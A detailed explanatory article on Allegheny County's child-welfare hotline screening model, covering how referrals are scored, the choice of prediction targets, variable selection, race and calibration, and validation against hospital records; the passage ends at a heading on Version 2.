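# The Allegheny Family Screening Tool: which human choices decided which families were investigated

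## How does a call about a child become an investigation?

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate and which to close. Staff at the telephone hotline run by the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) have used it since August 2016. The model uses records the county already holds, such as earlier child welfare reports, jail bookings and juvenile probation, to calculate a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a higher predicted chance of later trouble, above all of a court ordering the child's removal from home. A research team under Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the first version, which the county has since replaced with newer ones. The tool was still in use at the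 end of October 2026, when the department's public page on it, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described it in the present tense.

The county calls each report a referral. One referral can name several children, their parents, the alleged perpetrator and any other adults in the home. The county "screens in" a referral when it opens an investigation and "screens out" a referral when it closes it without one. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the hotline received 15,768 referrals in 2017. Call screeners take the calls, and supervisors oversee the screeners. In April 2019 the department had 23 screener posts. As few as four screeners were on duty on a weekend evening and as many as fifteen on a weekday afternoon. A typical referral took 30 to 60 minutes.

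### Two kinds of referral

Pennsylvania law divides calls into two categories before anyone at the hotline decides anything. Allegations of physical abuse, sexual abuse, or severe neglect count as "child protective services" (CPS) referrals. The county must start investigating every CPS referral within 24 hours. The investigator then determines whether abuse occurred, and a finding of abuse can put the perpetrator on a state registry.

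The rest are "general protective services" (GPS) referrals. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) gives neglect, truancy and substance use by parents as examples. The county may investigate a GPS referral or close it without further assessment. A GPS investigation covers the child's safety and what support the family might need. It cannot put anyone on the registry, but under the tool's first version, about 9 percent of investigated GPS referrals led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days.

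The tool is meant to help with GPS referrals, which far outnumber CPS referrals. CPS referrals made up 17 percent of all reports in 2015, by the developers' count in Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection that reprints their original 2017 methodology. In the later evaluation, they made up about 21 percent before the tool was introduced and 18 percent afterward.

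### One call from start to finish

Take an invented case. On a weekday morning in the autumn of 2016, a first-grade teacher rings the hotline about a boy of six. He comes to school hungry and in the same dirty clothes, he has missed a lot of days, and he says that his mother sleeps all afternoon. He has a sister of fourteen. The teacher has seen no injuries, so this is a GPS referral. (She could also have rung the state's hotline, ChildLine, which would have emailed her report to the county.)

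The screener first asks the teacher for as much information as possible, including names, ages, addresses, who lives with whom, and exactly what she saw. The screener then searches the records. In Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation that the county commissioned, screeners described how they did this just before the tool was introduced. They checked the child welfare case system for an open case or past involvement, looked through court databases, and used a program called ClientView to see what records other agencies had on the family. A ClientView search usually took 10 to 15 minutes but could take an hour or more for a family with a long history. Some screeners ran one for nearly every report, while others did so for fewer than half.

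That unevenness was a large part of why the county wanted a model. The developers pointed out that staff might count a father's recent trouble with the law towards an investigation in one referral and ignore it completely in another. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) observed in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that screeners, with so much to read and little time, had often relied heavily on the allegation itself.

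Next the screener gives two ratings, one for risk and one for the threat to the child's safety. Each runs from 1 to 3, and their product is the combined rating, according to a research summary that Allegheny County DHS published in April 2024. In the tool's first months, the screener had to enter both ratings before looking at the tool's score, because the boxes locked afterwards. One screener asked Hornby Zeller's evaluators for the lock to be removed. "Risk" also has two meanings here, which worried at least one member of the department's staff. Screeners were used to thinking of an imminent danger of serious harm, whereas the tool's predictions cover the next two years.

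The screener then clicks a button, and the software calculates a score for each child on the referral, including the fourteen-year-old sister, whom the teacher didn't mention. The screen shows only the highest score, which in this example is 13.

To make the scale, the developers ranked past cases by predicted risk, with one entry for each child in each referral, and divided the ranking into twenty equal groups called ventiles. A score of 20 means that the child's predicted risk is in the top 5 percent. A 13 means that at least 60 percent of the entries rank lower and 35 percent are in higher groups. The score is therefore a rank, though it is easy to misread as a probability. The developers' 2017 figures show that 36 percent of the children whom the first model ranked in the top 7 percent of a test sample went into foster care within two years.

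The usual measure of how well the model ranks children is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model ranked a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed from home above a randomly chosen child whom a court did not remove. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Vaithianathan and colleagues measured an AUC of about 0.76 for the tool's second version, which means that the model put roughly one in four such pairs in the wrong order. Because the AUC measures only the order of the scores, people have to decide separately how high a score should be before the county sends someone out.

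At a score of 13, the software does not push the decision either way, though the county attached a "mandatory" label to very high scores. The screener writes up the referral and, in this example, recommends closing it and telling the mother about a family support centre. The supervisor approves or changes the recommendation. To learn more first, the supervisor can order a field screen, in which a worker checks on the child's safety and well-being before anyone decides whether a full investigation is warranted.

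If the supervisor screens the referral in, it goes to one of five regional offices or stays with the intake office, and an investigator takes over. The investigator, later caseworkers and the courts never see the score. The department and the developers debated this restriction at length before the launch, and in 2019 the department planned to look at wider uses, such as showing the score to the managers who oversee investigations. According to Allegheny County DHS, the restriction was still in place in April 2024.

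The score can affect whether a family is investigated, but it has no direct effect on what the investigator concludes, whether the department opens a case or whether a judge orders a removal. These stages are not completely separate from screening, because the screener's notes on the family's history have traditionally gone to the investigator too. An investigator may well react to the same jail booking that raised the score.

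### How much is settled before the score can matter

For a large share of calls, the score has no bearing on the outcome or there is no score at all. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined the hotline's decisions between January 2015 and December 2017, limiting its analysis to referrals in which staff had both a score and a choice. It found scores for 92.5 percent of referrals after the launch. It then excluded the 19 percent that the law requires the county to investigate, and 19 percent of the rest because those families already had an open investigation and the screener had nothing to decide.

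Start with 1,000 referrals, then. About 925 have a score, some 750 remain after the legal rule, and a little over 600 remain after the open investigations. Roughly six in ten. (The percentages may mix counts of referrals with counts of children, so nobody should lean on the last digit.)

The score can influence at most six in ten referrals, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that even among these, what the caller says is often enough to settle the decision. Staff also decide some referrals that have no score. Some families get none because the county holds nothing on anyone in the household beyond details like age, gender and address. Staff decide GPS referrals about these families as they did before the tool. Under the tool's first version, they screened in 23 percent of them, compared with 41 percent of GPS referrals overall.

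The order of the steps can also make the score irrelevant. In late 2017 the hotline was short of staff and calls were piling up, so screeners stopped following the full procedure. They sorted referrals by the allegation alone into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious. Some referrals in the last group had high scores when someone ran the tool, in some cases a week or two later. Allegheny County DHS admitted that it was lucky to notice, since it had no monitoring and frontline managers had not reported the problem. It has since begun tracking how long each referral waits for a score and for a decision.

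Before hotline staff had a score, when they relied on their own discretion, a family with a GPS referral had a close to even chance of being investigated. The developers' 2017 report, which has the longest run of figures, shows that the hotline screened in 48 percent of GPS referrals (55,513 of 116,436) between April 2010 and early May 2016. Those totals almost certainly count children rather than calls, because they come to about 19,000 a year, and the county logged only 11,751 GPS referrals in all of 2017. The department's own figure for the year to November 2015 is 45.5 percent.

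It is less clear whether staff were picking the right half. When the developers scored old referrals with the new model, they found that staff had screened out one in four of those in the highest-risk group. The department has often quoted this figure, along with another showing that staff had screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases. But the developers' table of risk groups gives 24 percent for the low group. Perhaps the two figures define "lowest" differently. If 48 percent is right, staff before 2016 hardly distinguished the lowest-risk families from average ones, but if 24 percent is right, they already tended to screen out families the model would score as low risk.

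### Two rules that changed with the tool

When the county launched the tool in August 2016, it also changed the roles of screeners and supervisors at the hotline. Hornby Zeller's evaluators interviewed 23 administrators, supervisors and screeners in July 2016. At that time, screeners gathered the information and often gave their opinion, but the supervisor made the decision. Under the new policy, the screener rates the case, runs the tool and makes a recommendation, which the supervisor approves or changes. The county intended this change, as administrators listed increasing the number of people making screening decisions among the project's goals.

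Accounts differ on how much of the decision has shifted from supervisors to call screeners. Allegheny County DHS insisted in 2019 that only supervisors decide. De-Arteaga and colleagues say the screener decides and needs a supervisor's approval only to screen out a referral labeled "mandatory". Hornby Zeller Associates' description falls between these two and is probably the best guide to the formal procedure, because it comes from an evaluation of that procedure. In practice, the answer depends on how often supervisors change screeners' recommendations. If they seldom do, the screener who talked to the teacher now has the most influence over the decision.

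The county also changed which reports required a field screen. Before the tool, staff could not screen out a GPS report involving a child aged six or under without one. The county had this rule because the great majority of deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment happen to children of that age. When the tool launched, the county narrowed the rule to children aged three or under who were affected by the allegations. It also began requiring a field screen when a family reached its fourth referral in two years without an investigation, and when the report involved children in home or online schooling. Screeners could still ask for a field screen whenever they wanted more information.

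So children aged four to six lost a guaranteed check in the same month that the county began scoring referrals. In the first impact evaluation, which Stanford University researchers carried out for the county, children whom the hotline screened out were generally no more likely than before to be referred again. The exception was children aged four to six, whose re-referrals rose by a small but statistically significant amount. The department linked this to the field-screen rule, which seems reasonable because the rise appeared only in the age group that the rule change affected. Any comparison of the hotline before and after August 2016 may therefore reflect the rule change as well as the score.

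### When is a stage decisive?

By the time the supervisor gives approval, quite a few people have made choices that affect the boy's family. Some made them years before the teacher's call, without knowing the family existed. We can compare these choices by calling a stage decisive for a family if a different choice there, with everything else unchanged, would have changed whether the county investigated.

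Suppose the supervisor closes the boy's referral at a score of 13. The classification was decisive, because if the teacher had reported a beating, the referral would have fallen under CPS and an investigation would have followed automatically. If the developers had picked somewhat different records and the score had been 15, the supervisor would very likely still have closed the referral, so the choice of records would not have been decisive for this family. But if the records had raised the model's prediction of removal to 18, the "mandatory" label would have appeared and the supervisor might have gone along with it. If the teacher had called in July 2016, the boy's age alone would have required a field screen before the referral could be closed, whatever anyone thought of the allegation. Whether an investigation followed would then have depended on what the worker found.

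A different choice at any one of several stages can change whether a family is investigated. Sometimes no single stage is decisive, because there were two sufficient reasons to investigate and removing either would have changed nothing. So nobody can divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100 percent. It is also impossible to rerun a real referral with one choice changed, so the evidence has to come from groups of similar families who were subject to different rules, or from accidents such as a period when scores were wrong.

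This test applies to several choices. People had to decide what the model should predict and which records and statistical method it should use. They also had to decide how to turn the scores of several children into one household score, and what score should trigger a mandatory investigation. On each call, screeners and supervisors decide what to do when a score looks wrong and when to overrule the tool. The county can also revise the tool, which affects every later family.

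## Who chose what the tool predicts?

The county had its data long before it decided to use them to screen families. In 2014 it invited proposals for tools that would use its integrated records to make decisions about services more consistent, give the most vulnerable clients a fairer share of public resources, and improve the health and safety of residents generally. None of these aims was specific to child abuse, and a tool for allocating housing could have met them just as well. Vaithianathan's team won the contract that autumn from among fifteen proposals.

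Accounts differ on how much was still undecided when the county chose the research team. The developers' 2017 report, which Allegheny County DHS reprinted, describes the winning proposal as already focused on the moment when someone reports a child. An older version of the department's public page describes months of joint exploration after the award, before the county and the researchers decided to start with child welfare. These accounts may both be right, since the county didn't have to use the team for exactly what it had proposed. By mid-2015, the county and the researchers had settled on the hotline as the "most promising, ethical, and readily implemented" use of prediction in child protection.

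The tool was easy to implement because hotline staff could already look up the records, so the county did not have to open them to anyone new. The county commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at Berkeley. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services called them an independent team and agreed with them that, because the tool was more accurate than existing decisions, not using it would raise significant ethical issues. But the developers' report lists both reviewers as members of the consortium that won the contract. The reviewers' argument also depends on the choice of target, because "more accurate" here means more accurate at predicting the outcomes the developers chose. Anyone who doubts that those outcomes are good measures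 of harm has much less reason to accept the ethical conclusion.

The effect of a high score on a family also depends on where the county uses the model. At the hotline, where someone has already reported the family, a high score makes an investigation more likely. The developers acknowledged that investigations can hurt families and argued that, all else being equal, society should want as few of them as possible. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate model that the county later used to help decide which families to prioritize in Hello Baby, a prevention program. If that model ranks a family too high, the family is offered help it doesn't need, whereas the same mistake at the hotline can lead to an investigation.

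### Why not predict maltreatment?

The county wanted to know how likely a child was to come to harm if nobody did anything, which the developers called latent risk. To measure it, they would have needed records of children who were reported and then left entirely alone, so that they could count how many came to harm over the next two years. Researchers who predict hospital readmissions can do something close to this by studying patients who received no services after discharge. Child welfare agencies have no such records. In Allegheny County, staff had investigated about half of the children, and whatever followed (services, court orders, a frightened parent changing their behavior) affected what happened to those children next.

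The developers needed an outcome that the county had on file. An obvious candidate was substantiated maltreatment, an official finding that abuse or neglect took place. The team's two leaders used this target in New Zealand. *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, by Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, describes a model fitted to substantiated findings about children born in 2010. The developers dropped the idea in Allegheny County because most calls there are General Protective Services (GPS) referrals, for which substantiation does not have a very meaningful definition. Using it would not have protected them from the later criticism, because a substantiated finding is also an agency's decision.

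Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are much harder to dispute. Pennsylvania calls them Act 33 events, after the law that requires a review of each one. But the developers found only 21 children who had such an event more than 50 days after a hotline call made between April 2010 and February 2015, too few to fit a model with dozens of variables. (The 50-day gap was meant to exclude calls about the same incident.) Staff, working without the tool, had screened out 10 of the 21.

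A more medical target, such as doctors' diagnoses, may not give a more useful score. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* (2026) tested a model that predicted abuse and neglect among children aged 10 and under from claims to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The model flagged 98.5 percent of the children with maltreatment but correctly cleared only 9.5 percent of the others. Its AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.78 for the Allegheny tool, though the two aren't directly comparable because the Medicaid model used only insurance claims.

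The developers and the county also chose the two-year horizon. They wanted to predict what they called "long arc risk" rather than the immediate danger that screeners are used to judging. They argued that a doctor treating an emergency may benefit from a warning that the patient is likely to be back in hospital within the year, because it draws attention to things outside the emergency. Similarly, the score was supposed to add the family's history to what the screener had heard on the phone.

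*A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families* (2018), a *Wired* excerpt from Virginia Eubanks's book, describes two real cases in which this choice made a difference. In November 2016, Eubanks sat beside a call screener, Pat Gordon, and tried to guess the scores the tool would give two boys. Someone had left the first, a six-year-old, crying on a porch. A week later, a worker at a homeless services agency reported that he was dirty and that there were rumors about his mother and drugs. His family had no other record. The second boy, who was fourteen, lived in a cold, cluttered house with a broken window, and his family had a long history with county programs. Eubanks guessed 4 for the younger boy and 6 for the older one. The tool gave them 5 and 14.

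This is quite reasonable as an estimate of which family the child welfare system would still be dealing with two years later, particularly since the first version of the tool took no account of the allegation. It looks backwards as an estimate of who was in danger that week, which is what the screener was judging. The tool's designers intended this difference.

### Two predictions about two groups of children

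The developers got to their targets by asking what a good hotline decision would look like in hindsight. If staff close a referral and nobody ever needs to call about the child again, closing it was probably right. If staff investigate and a court later removes the child, there was probably serious trouble to find. Version 1 therefore had two models, which predicted:

- the chance that the hotline would receive another referral about the child within two years, *given that staff screened the current one out*;
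- the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years, *given that staff screened the current referral in*.

Re-referral is far more common than removal. Among children referred from March 2010 to April 2014, callers again reported 53 percent of the screened-out children and 45 percent of the screened-in children within two years. Courts placed 13 percent of the screened-in children in foster care, and 5 percent of the screened-out children.

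The "given that" clauses avoid one problem by limiting the prediction of removal to investigated children. Removal was more than twice as common after an investigation, so a model fitted to all the children would have given higher scores to the kinds of family the old staff tended to investigate.

The removal model's predictions depend on which families staff chose to investigate. The developers fitted the model only to children whom staff had selected for investigation, using information the model never had, but the county runs it on every child in a referral. In a hypothetical group of 100 families with identical records, staff listen to the callers and investigate the 40 families that sound worst, and courts remove children from 8 of them. A model fitted to those 40 gives every family with the same records a 20 percent chance of removal, including the next family, whose caller is annoyed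 about noise. If staff had investigated all 100 and courts had removed children from 10, the model's estimate would have been 10 percent.

An overestimate that was the same for all families would not affect the score, because the score is only a rank. It would distort the ranking if staff had been more selective about investigating some kinds of family than others. For instance, if they had investigated white families only on alarming calls and Black families on almost any call, the model would overstate white families' risk relative to Black families'. The bias could just as easily run the other way, and the removal figures alone cannot show which happened.

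An investigation can also produce the outcome the model predicts. Catherine Volponi, who directs a project that gives free legal help to parents in these cases, described to Eubanks how a report of children home alone might lead a mother to admit using marijuana, and then bring her before a judge who strongly disapproves of it. If the judge removes the children, the data will include a removal within two years of the first call, even though nothing the caller reported would have justified one.

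The re-referral model has a different weakness. People may call again for reasons that have little to do with danger. In a letter to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018), the child welfare advocate Richard Wexler argued that if someone reports a family because it is poor, and it is still poor a year later, someone may well mistake its poverty for neglect and report it again. The second call about the six-year-old Eubanks describes would have counted as a re-referral regardless of what had happened on the porch. A review of her book, *Automating Inequality*, adds that some calls are malicious and that anonymous callers are impossible to weed out.

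### Why Version 2 dropped re-referral

By the time Version 2 replaced the first in December 2018, the developers had come to agree with much of this. Vaithianathan and colleagues gave four reasons for keeping only the removal model. A high re-referral score might mean that the child was caught up in a custody dispute or another quarrel that led to repeated calls about the same thing. Reporting is also the most racially uneven step in the whole process, so a model of future reports tended to overrepresent Black children. Screeners often did not think that calls with high re-referral scores deserved an investigation. And when the developers compared both sets of scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral scores added no information beyond the removal scores.

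Eubanks cites a 2010 study of the county which found that people called the hotline about Black and biracial families three and a half times as often as about white families. The study traced most of the racial disproportion in the county's child welfare services to these calls, and much less to how staff screened them. Eubanks therefore thought the county had applied its model to the wrong step. The county has far more control over its screeners than over callers, which explains the choice. But in Version 1, it used future calls as half of its definition of risk.

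The developers noted another warning sign in 2017, though they did not list it among their reasons. In late 2014 Pennsylvania widened both its definition of maltreatment and the group of people legally required to report it, and calls went up. Such a change in the law affects re-referral even if nothing has changed in any child's home. The re-referral model did worse on referrals from 2014, whose two-year outcome period extended into the new rules. Its AUC was 0.68 for that year and 0.73 overall. In the version without race as a variable, which the county chose, the AUC was 0.70 for 2014 and 0.72 overall, a difference that could be noise. The developers saw no similar decline in the removal model.

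An example from Vaithianathan and colleagues shows the effect of dropping the re-referral model. A referral names two children. The older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and the younger child scores 7 and 11. Version 1 showed staff the highest of the four scores, so the screener would see 15. With the removal model alone, the highest score is 12. The family, the call and the records are the same, but the score is three points lower because people chose to stop predicting re-referral.

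For most families in that position, three points probably made no difference to the outcome. The "mandatory" label depended on the removal score alone, so a high re-referral score could never trigger it. The county counted scores of 15 and above as high, and under Version 1 staff investigated 47 percent of referrals in the high category and 42 percent in the medium one. The gap could matter more under later rules. By April 2024, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the software set the default to "screen out" when the score was 12 or less and every child was at least seven years old. At 15 there was no default. For a household with older children, then, the choice of target could decide which way the software leaned before the supervisor had read anything. (Version 2 changed the records and the statistical method as well, so a real family's score could have moved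 for several reasons at once.)

### Is removal a measure of harm?

Eubanks's central objection, which applies to both targets, is that the tool models people's decisions rather than child abuse. Neighbors and teachers decide which families to report, and the agency and the family courts decide which children to remove. The county's own list of conditions that can count as maltreatment includes many that come with being poor, such as homelessness, too little food or inadequate clothing. If the people making these decisions confuse poverty with neglect, a model fitted to the decisions will reproduce that confusion. She concludes that human discretion remains, but that the county has moved it from the mostly working-class women at the call center to an international team of economists and data analysts.

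On January 31, 2018, the county published a statement saying that Eubanks's piece had numerous inaccuracies. It objected to her description of the tool as targeting poor families, and to her claim that a high enough score "automatically triggers an investigation". In her answer two weeks later, Eubanks (2018) quoted Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data office: "We definitely oversample the poor." She also argued that "automatically" fits any process that goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. The county has the better case on that point, since supervisors often stopped the process. Neither dispute affects her main argument, that the outcomes the tool predicts are themselves decisions.

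Allegheny County DHS answered that argument in 2019. It said removal is "reasonably independent" of the county's child welfare system because judges order removals and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers in court. It said re-referrals are independent too, because they come from the community. The second half of this answer was already out of date, since the county had just dropped re-referral partly because of who the community reports. Independence from the agency also doesn't make a target a good measure of harm.

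The argument about judges is stronger, because a court hearing is a real check and a removal is far more serious than a phone call. But judges rule only on the cases that reach them, and cases reach them in large part because of the investigation that the hotline started. In 2017 the developers had described a placement as a sign that child protection workers were worried enough to physically remove the child, which sounds much less independent. Two years later, Vaithianathan and colleagues wrote that there were "valid concerns" that the tool might predict how institutions respond to a family rather than the underlying danger to the child. By then the developers and their best-known critic agreed on what the problem was but not on how bad it was.

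The county has since changed how it publicly describes the target. In April 2024 the department still described it as safety issues so significant that a judge would order the child's removal. By October 2026 its public page described the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Unless the county has also changed the target itself, the page now describes the outcome the county wants to predict, harm, instead of the one it can measure, court-ordered removal.

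### Checking the scores against hospital records

Whether removal is a reasonable stand-in for harm is partly a factual question, and the developers tried to answer it with hospital records, which the child welfare system had not produced. For Version 1, they had a third party match the names of 64,371 referred children with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, and found that about a quarter had been there at least once. Among children whose highest removal score was 20, 3.14 percent had a hospital visit for a physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those whose highest score was 1. For self-inflicted injuries, the figures were 0.65 and 0.03 percent. The rates for accidental falls, which depend less on how a child is treated, were much closer, at 5.25 and 3.79 percent.

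That is encouraging, but it isn't really a test of prediction. The hospital records went back to 2002 and the referrals only to 2010, which means many of the injuries happened before the referrals. An assault in 2009 could have brought a family to the county's attention and so raised a score in 2013. The comparison with deaths and near-deaths had the same flaw. A rise of ten percentage points in a child's predicted chance of removal was associated with a 50 percent rise in the chance of an Act 33 event, but some of the 127 children with such events were first reported to the hotline after the event.

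For Version 2, the developers also looked at visits after the referral. They compared children in high-risk referrals (a score of 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under) with all other referred children. The table gives odds ratios, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means that high-risk children were as likely as the others to have such a visit.

| Hospital visit after the referral | Non-Black children | Black children | All children |
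|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.73 (1.67–1.80) |
| Abusive injury | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.46 (1.34–1.59) |
| Suicide or self-harm | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 1.71 (1.48–1.97) |
| Cancer | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |

The first three rows are not close to 1 for either group. They should be if the score reflected only the habits of callers, caseworkers and judges, so removal carries some information about children getting hurt.

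The cancer row is a "placebo" test. Bad parenting doesn't cause childhood cancer, so a link between cancer and the score would suggest that the score reflected something else, such as how readily a family uses that hospital. Vaithianathan and colleagues saw no strong correlation and took this as a sign that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. The ratio for all children is compatible with 1, but for non-Black children it is 1.68, which is statistically significant and slightly higher than their ratio for abusive injuries. Cancer is rare, the interval is wide, and one odd result among a dozen comparisons may be luck. Still, this table doesn't justify the word "only", and some of the apparent link between the score and injuries among non-Black children may have nothing to do with maltreatment.

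The peer-reviewed version, *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2020), compared the top 5 percent of children by score with the bottom half. Injury visits were about three times as common in the top group (14.5 per 100 children against 4.9), and visits for abuse-related injuries were ten times as common (2.0 against 0.2). Even in the top group, 98 of every 100 children had no hospital visit for an abuse-related injury. This time there was no association with cancer. The contrast between the groups is sharper than in the table above mainly because the study leaves out everyone in the middle. Several of the tool's developers co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent.

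In both analyses the link between score and injury was stronger for white or non-Black children. The developers take this to mean that the tool is especially sensitive to the dangers facing white children, whom the system may be failing to protect. Eubanks's argument suggests that if people report Black families, and courts remove their children, at lower levels of danger, a high score for a Black child will reflect the risk of injury less and the system's behavior more. The odds ratios fit both readings because they compare high-scoring Black children with other Black children. A low ratio could come from fewer injuries among the high scorers or more injuries among the rest. You would need the injury rates of Black and white children with the same score to choose between the two readings.

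Hospital data have a bigger gap, which is that they rarely capture neglect, the main concern in most of the tool's cases. A child who is hungry, unwashed and missing school seldom ends up in an emergency room because of it. In the developers' first analysis, only 13 hospital visits in the two years after a referral had a code for abandonment or neglect. Those children had an average removal score of 17, the highest of any group, which supports the tool, but 13 cases are limited evidence. For the great majority of neglect referrals, there is no outside measure of harm to compare with the score.

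This evidence also can't show whether sending an investigator prevents injuries. That would take an experiment. Researchers in Larimer County, Colorado, ran a randomized trial of a similar hotline model and measured hospital stays for injuries, among other outcomes. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the gap between Black and white children in those hospital stays shrank by 56 percent. Allegheny County decided against a randomized trial of its own tool, mainly for practical reasons.

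## Which records and which model produce the score?

The developers next had to choose which data to base the prediction on. Allegheny County had an unusual amount of it because its data warehouse links records from many public agencies. The developers turned these records into variables, which are individual facts that a model can weight. They created variables for every person named in a referral, including other children, parents and the alleged perpetrator.

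| Records | Version 1 (August 2016) | Version 2 (December 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier referrals, findings, services and removals | Yes | Yes |
| Juvenile probation | Yes | Yes |
| County jail | Tested, but absent from the published list of weighted variables | Yes, 13 variables |
| Behavioral health (mental health and substance use) | Yes, including diagnoses | Only whether and how recently someone used services |
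| Public benefits | Yes | No |
| Poverty rate of the ZIP code | Yes | Yes |
| Birth records | No | Yes |
| Allegations in the current call | No | Yes |

The developers left out some records because of gaps in coverage. Only some of the local school districts shared data with the county, so Version 1 had no education records, and birth records did not yet reach the warehouse regularly. The child welfare history was also incomplete, because state law required the county to delete records of CPS referrals after a time.

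The records also cover some families much better than others. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Gerchick and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that the health records come from public agencies. If two mothers are treated for depression, one through a county program and the other through her employer's insurance, probably only the first has a record that the model can use. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) accept the general point, although several of them built the tool, and write that agencies keep more data on some families "simply by dint of being poor and on welfare".

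The tool still calculates a score when records are missing. In Version 2, the software enters a zero for any variable without data, and for many kinds of record a second variable shows that the data is missing. Without that second variable, a zero for months in jail can mean either that a man was never in jail or that the county has no data on him.

### How Version 1 got from 800 variables to 112

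The developers began with 76,964 rows of data, one for each child in each referral from April 2010 to April 2014. They had more than 800 variables, largely because they asked the same questions about different people and different periods. For example, they could ask whether the child, a sibling, a parent or the alleged perpetrator had ever been on juvenile probation, was currently on it, or had been on it within the last one, two or three years.

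They used a probit regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(removal) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ)

Each x is a variable, each b is its weight, and Φ is the curve that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. The computer finds the weights that best fit the past cases. People still have to decide which variables to include, and the developers' 2017 report, reprinted by Allegheny County DHS, explains how they did it:

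1. They added the variables to the regression in thirteen blocks, such as the child's own history or the parents' characteristics, and dropped every variable with a t-ratio below 1.6. The t-ratio is the size of a weight divided by the uncertainty in it.
2. They drew a random 30 percent of the rows, refitted the model and noted the t-ratios. They did this fifty times and kept the variables with t-ratios above 2.2.
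3. They estimated the final weights on 70 percent of the rows and used the other 30 percent to test the predictions.

This left 112 variables. The removal model used 71 and the re-referral model used 59, with 18 in both. The developers called both cut-offs "rather arbitrary" and said they had chosen them by trial and error.

The first cut-off is lenient. A variable with no real connection to removal has about an 11 percent chance of reaching 1.6 by luck, so about 90 out of 800 such variables would pass. The second is much stricter than it looks, because smaller samples produce smaller t-ratios. A t-ratio of 2.2 in 30 percent of the data corresponds to about 4 in all of it.

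Both have a technical problem. Siblings in one referral share most of their variables and often the same outcome, so two rows for them carry less information than two rows for unrelated children. The developers said that correlation between rows does not bias the weights. This is correct, but the correlation can make the weights look more certain than they are, which raises the t-ratios the developers used to choose variables. They mention no correction in their account of these steps.

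The ACLU saw the cut-offs as policy choices presented as technical ones, since a slightly different number could have changed whether a diagnosis or a history of public benefits counted against a family. At least 16 of the variables in the removal model concerned food stamps, cash assistance or Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with low incomes who are disabled or elderly. The developers did not report how many families' scores would have changed under other cut-offs, so it is hard to say how much the exact cut-offs mattered.

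Some selection of variables was useful, however. When Chouldechova and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to all 800 or so variables, it had an AUC of 0.70 on new cases, compared with 0.74 for a copy of the Version 1 model that used variables selected as before. The larger regression had so many variables that it fitted chance patterns in the old data, which did not recur in the new cases.

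### The decision to leave out race

The county was at first open to using race. After the ethical review and long discussions with staff, researchers and community groups, it decided that the model could include race if that substantially improved its accuracy. The developers fitted the model with and without race.

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for removal | 0.760 | 0.765 |
| Children in the mandatory group removed within two years | 22.3% | 22.6% |
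| Deaths and near-deaths in the mandatory group | 49% | 49% |
| Black children's share of the mandatory group | 51.4% | 56.3% |
| Black children's share of the low-risk group | 19.3% | 15.0% |

Race added almost nothing to accuracy but put noticeably more Black children in the group marked for mandatory investigation. The developers recommended leaving it out, and the county did. (The published list for the re-referral model still includes a count of the people in the referral whose race is recorded as "Unknown".)

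Black children made up 37.1 percent of the whole sample. Leaving out race cut their overrepresentation in the mandatory group from about 19 percentage points to 14. The developers said race still affected the scores through other variables, such as criminal justice history.

Leaving race out also meant that the same score did not mean the same thing for Black and white children. Statisticians call a score calibrated by race if, at each score, the outcome is equally common in every racial group:

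P(removal | score = s, race = g) = P(removal | score = s), for every s and g

Chouldechova and colleagues tested their copy of Version 1 on investigated children and found that its highest scores overstated white children's risk of removal relative to Black children's. Courts later removed about 50 percent of the Black children who scored 20, but only 30 percent of the white children with that score. A white child with a 20 had about the same chance of removal as a Black child with an 18.

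By that measure the model scored white children too high, and correcting it would mean raising Black children's scores relative to white children's. The researchers considered adjusting the scores within each racial group. Whether that would be fairer depends on whether removal reflects danger equally well for Black and white children. The calibration figures cannot show whether it does, because they compare predicted removals with actual removals.

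### What changed in Version 2

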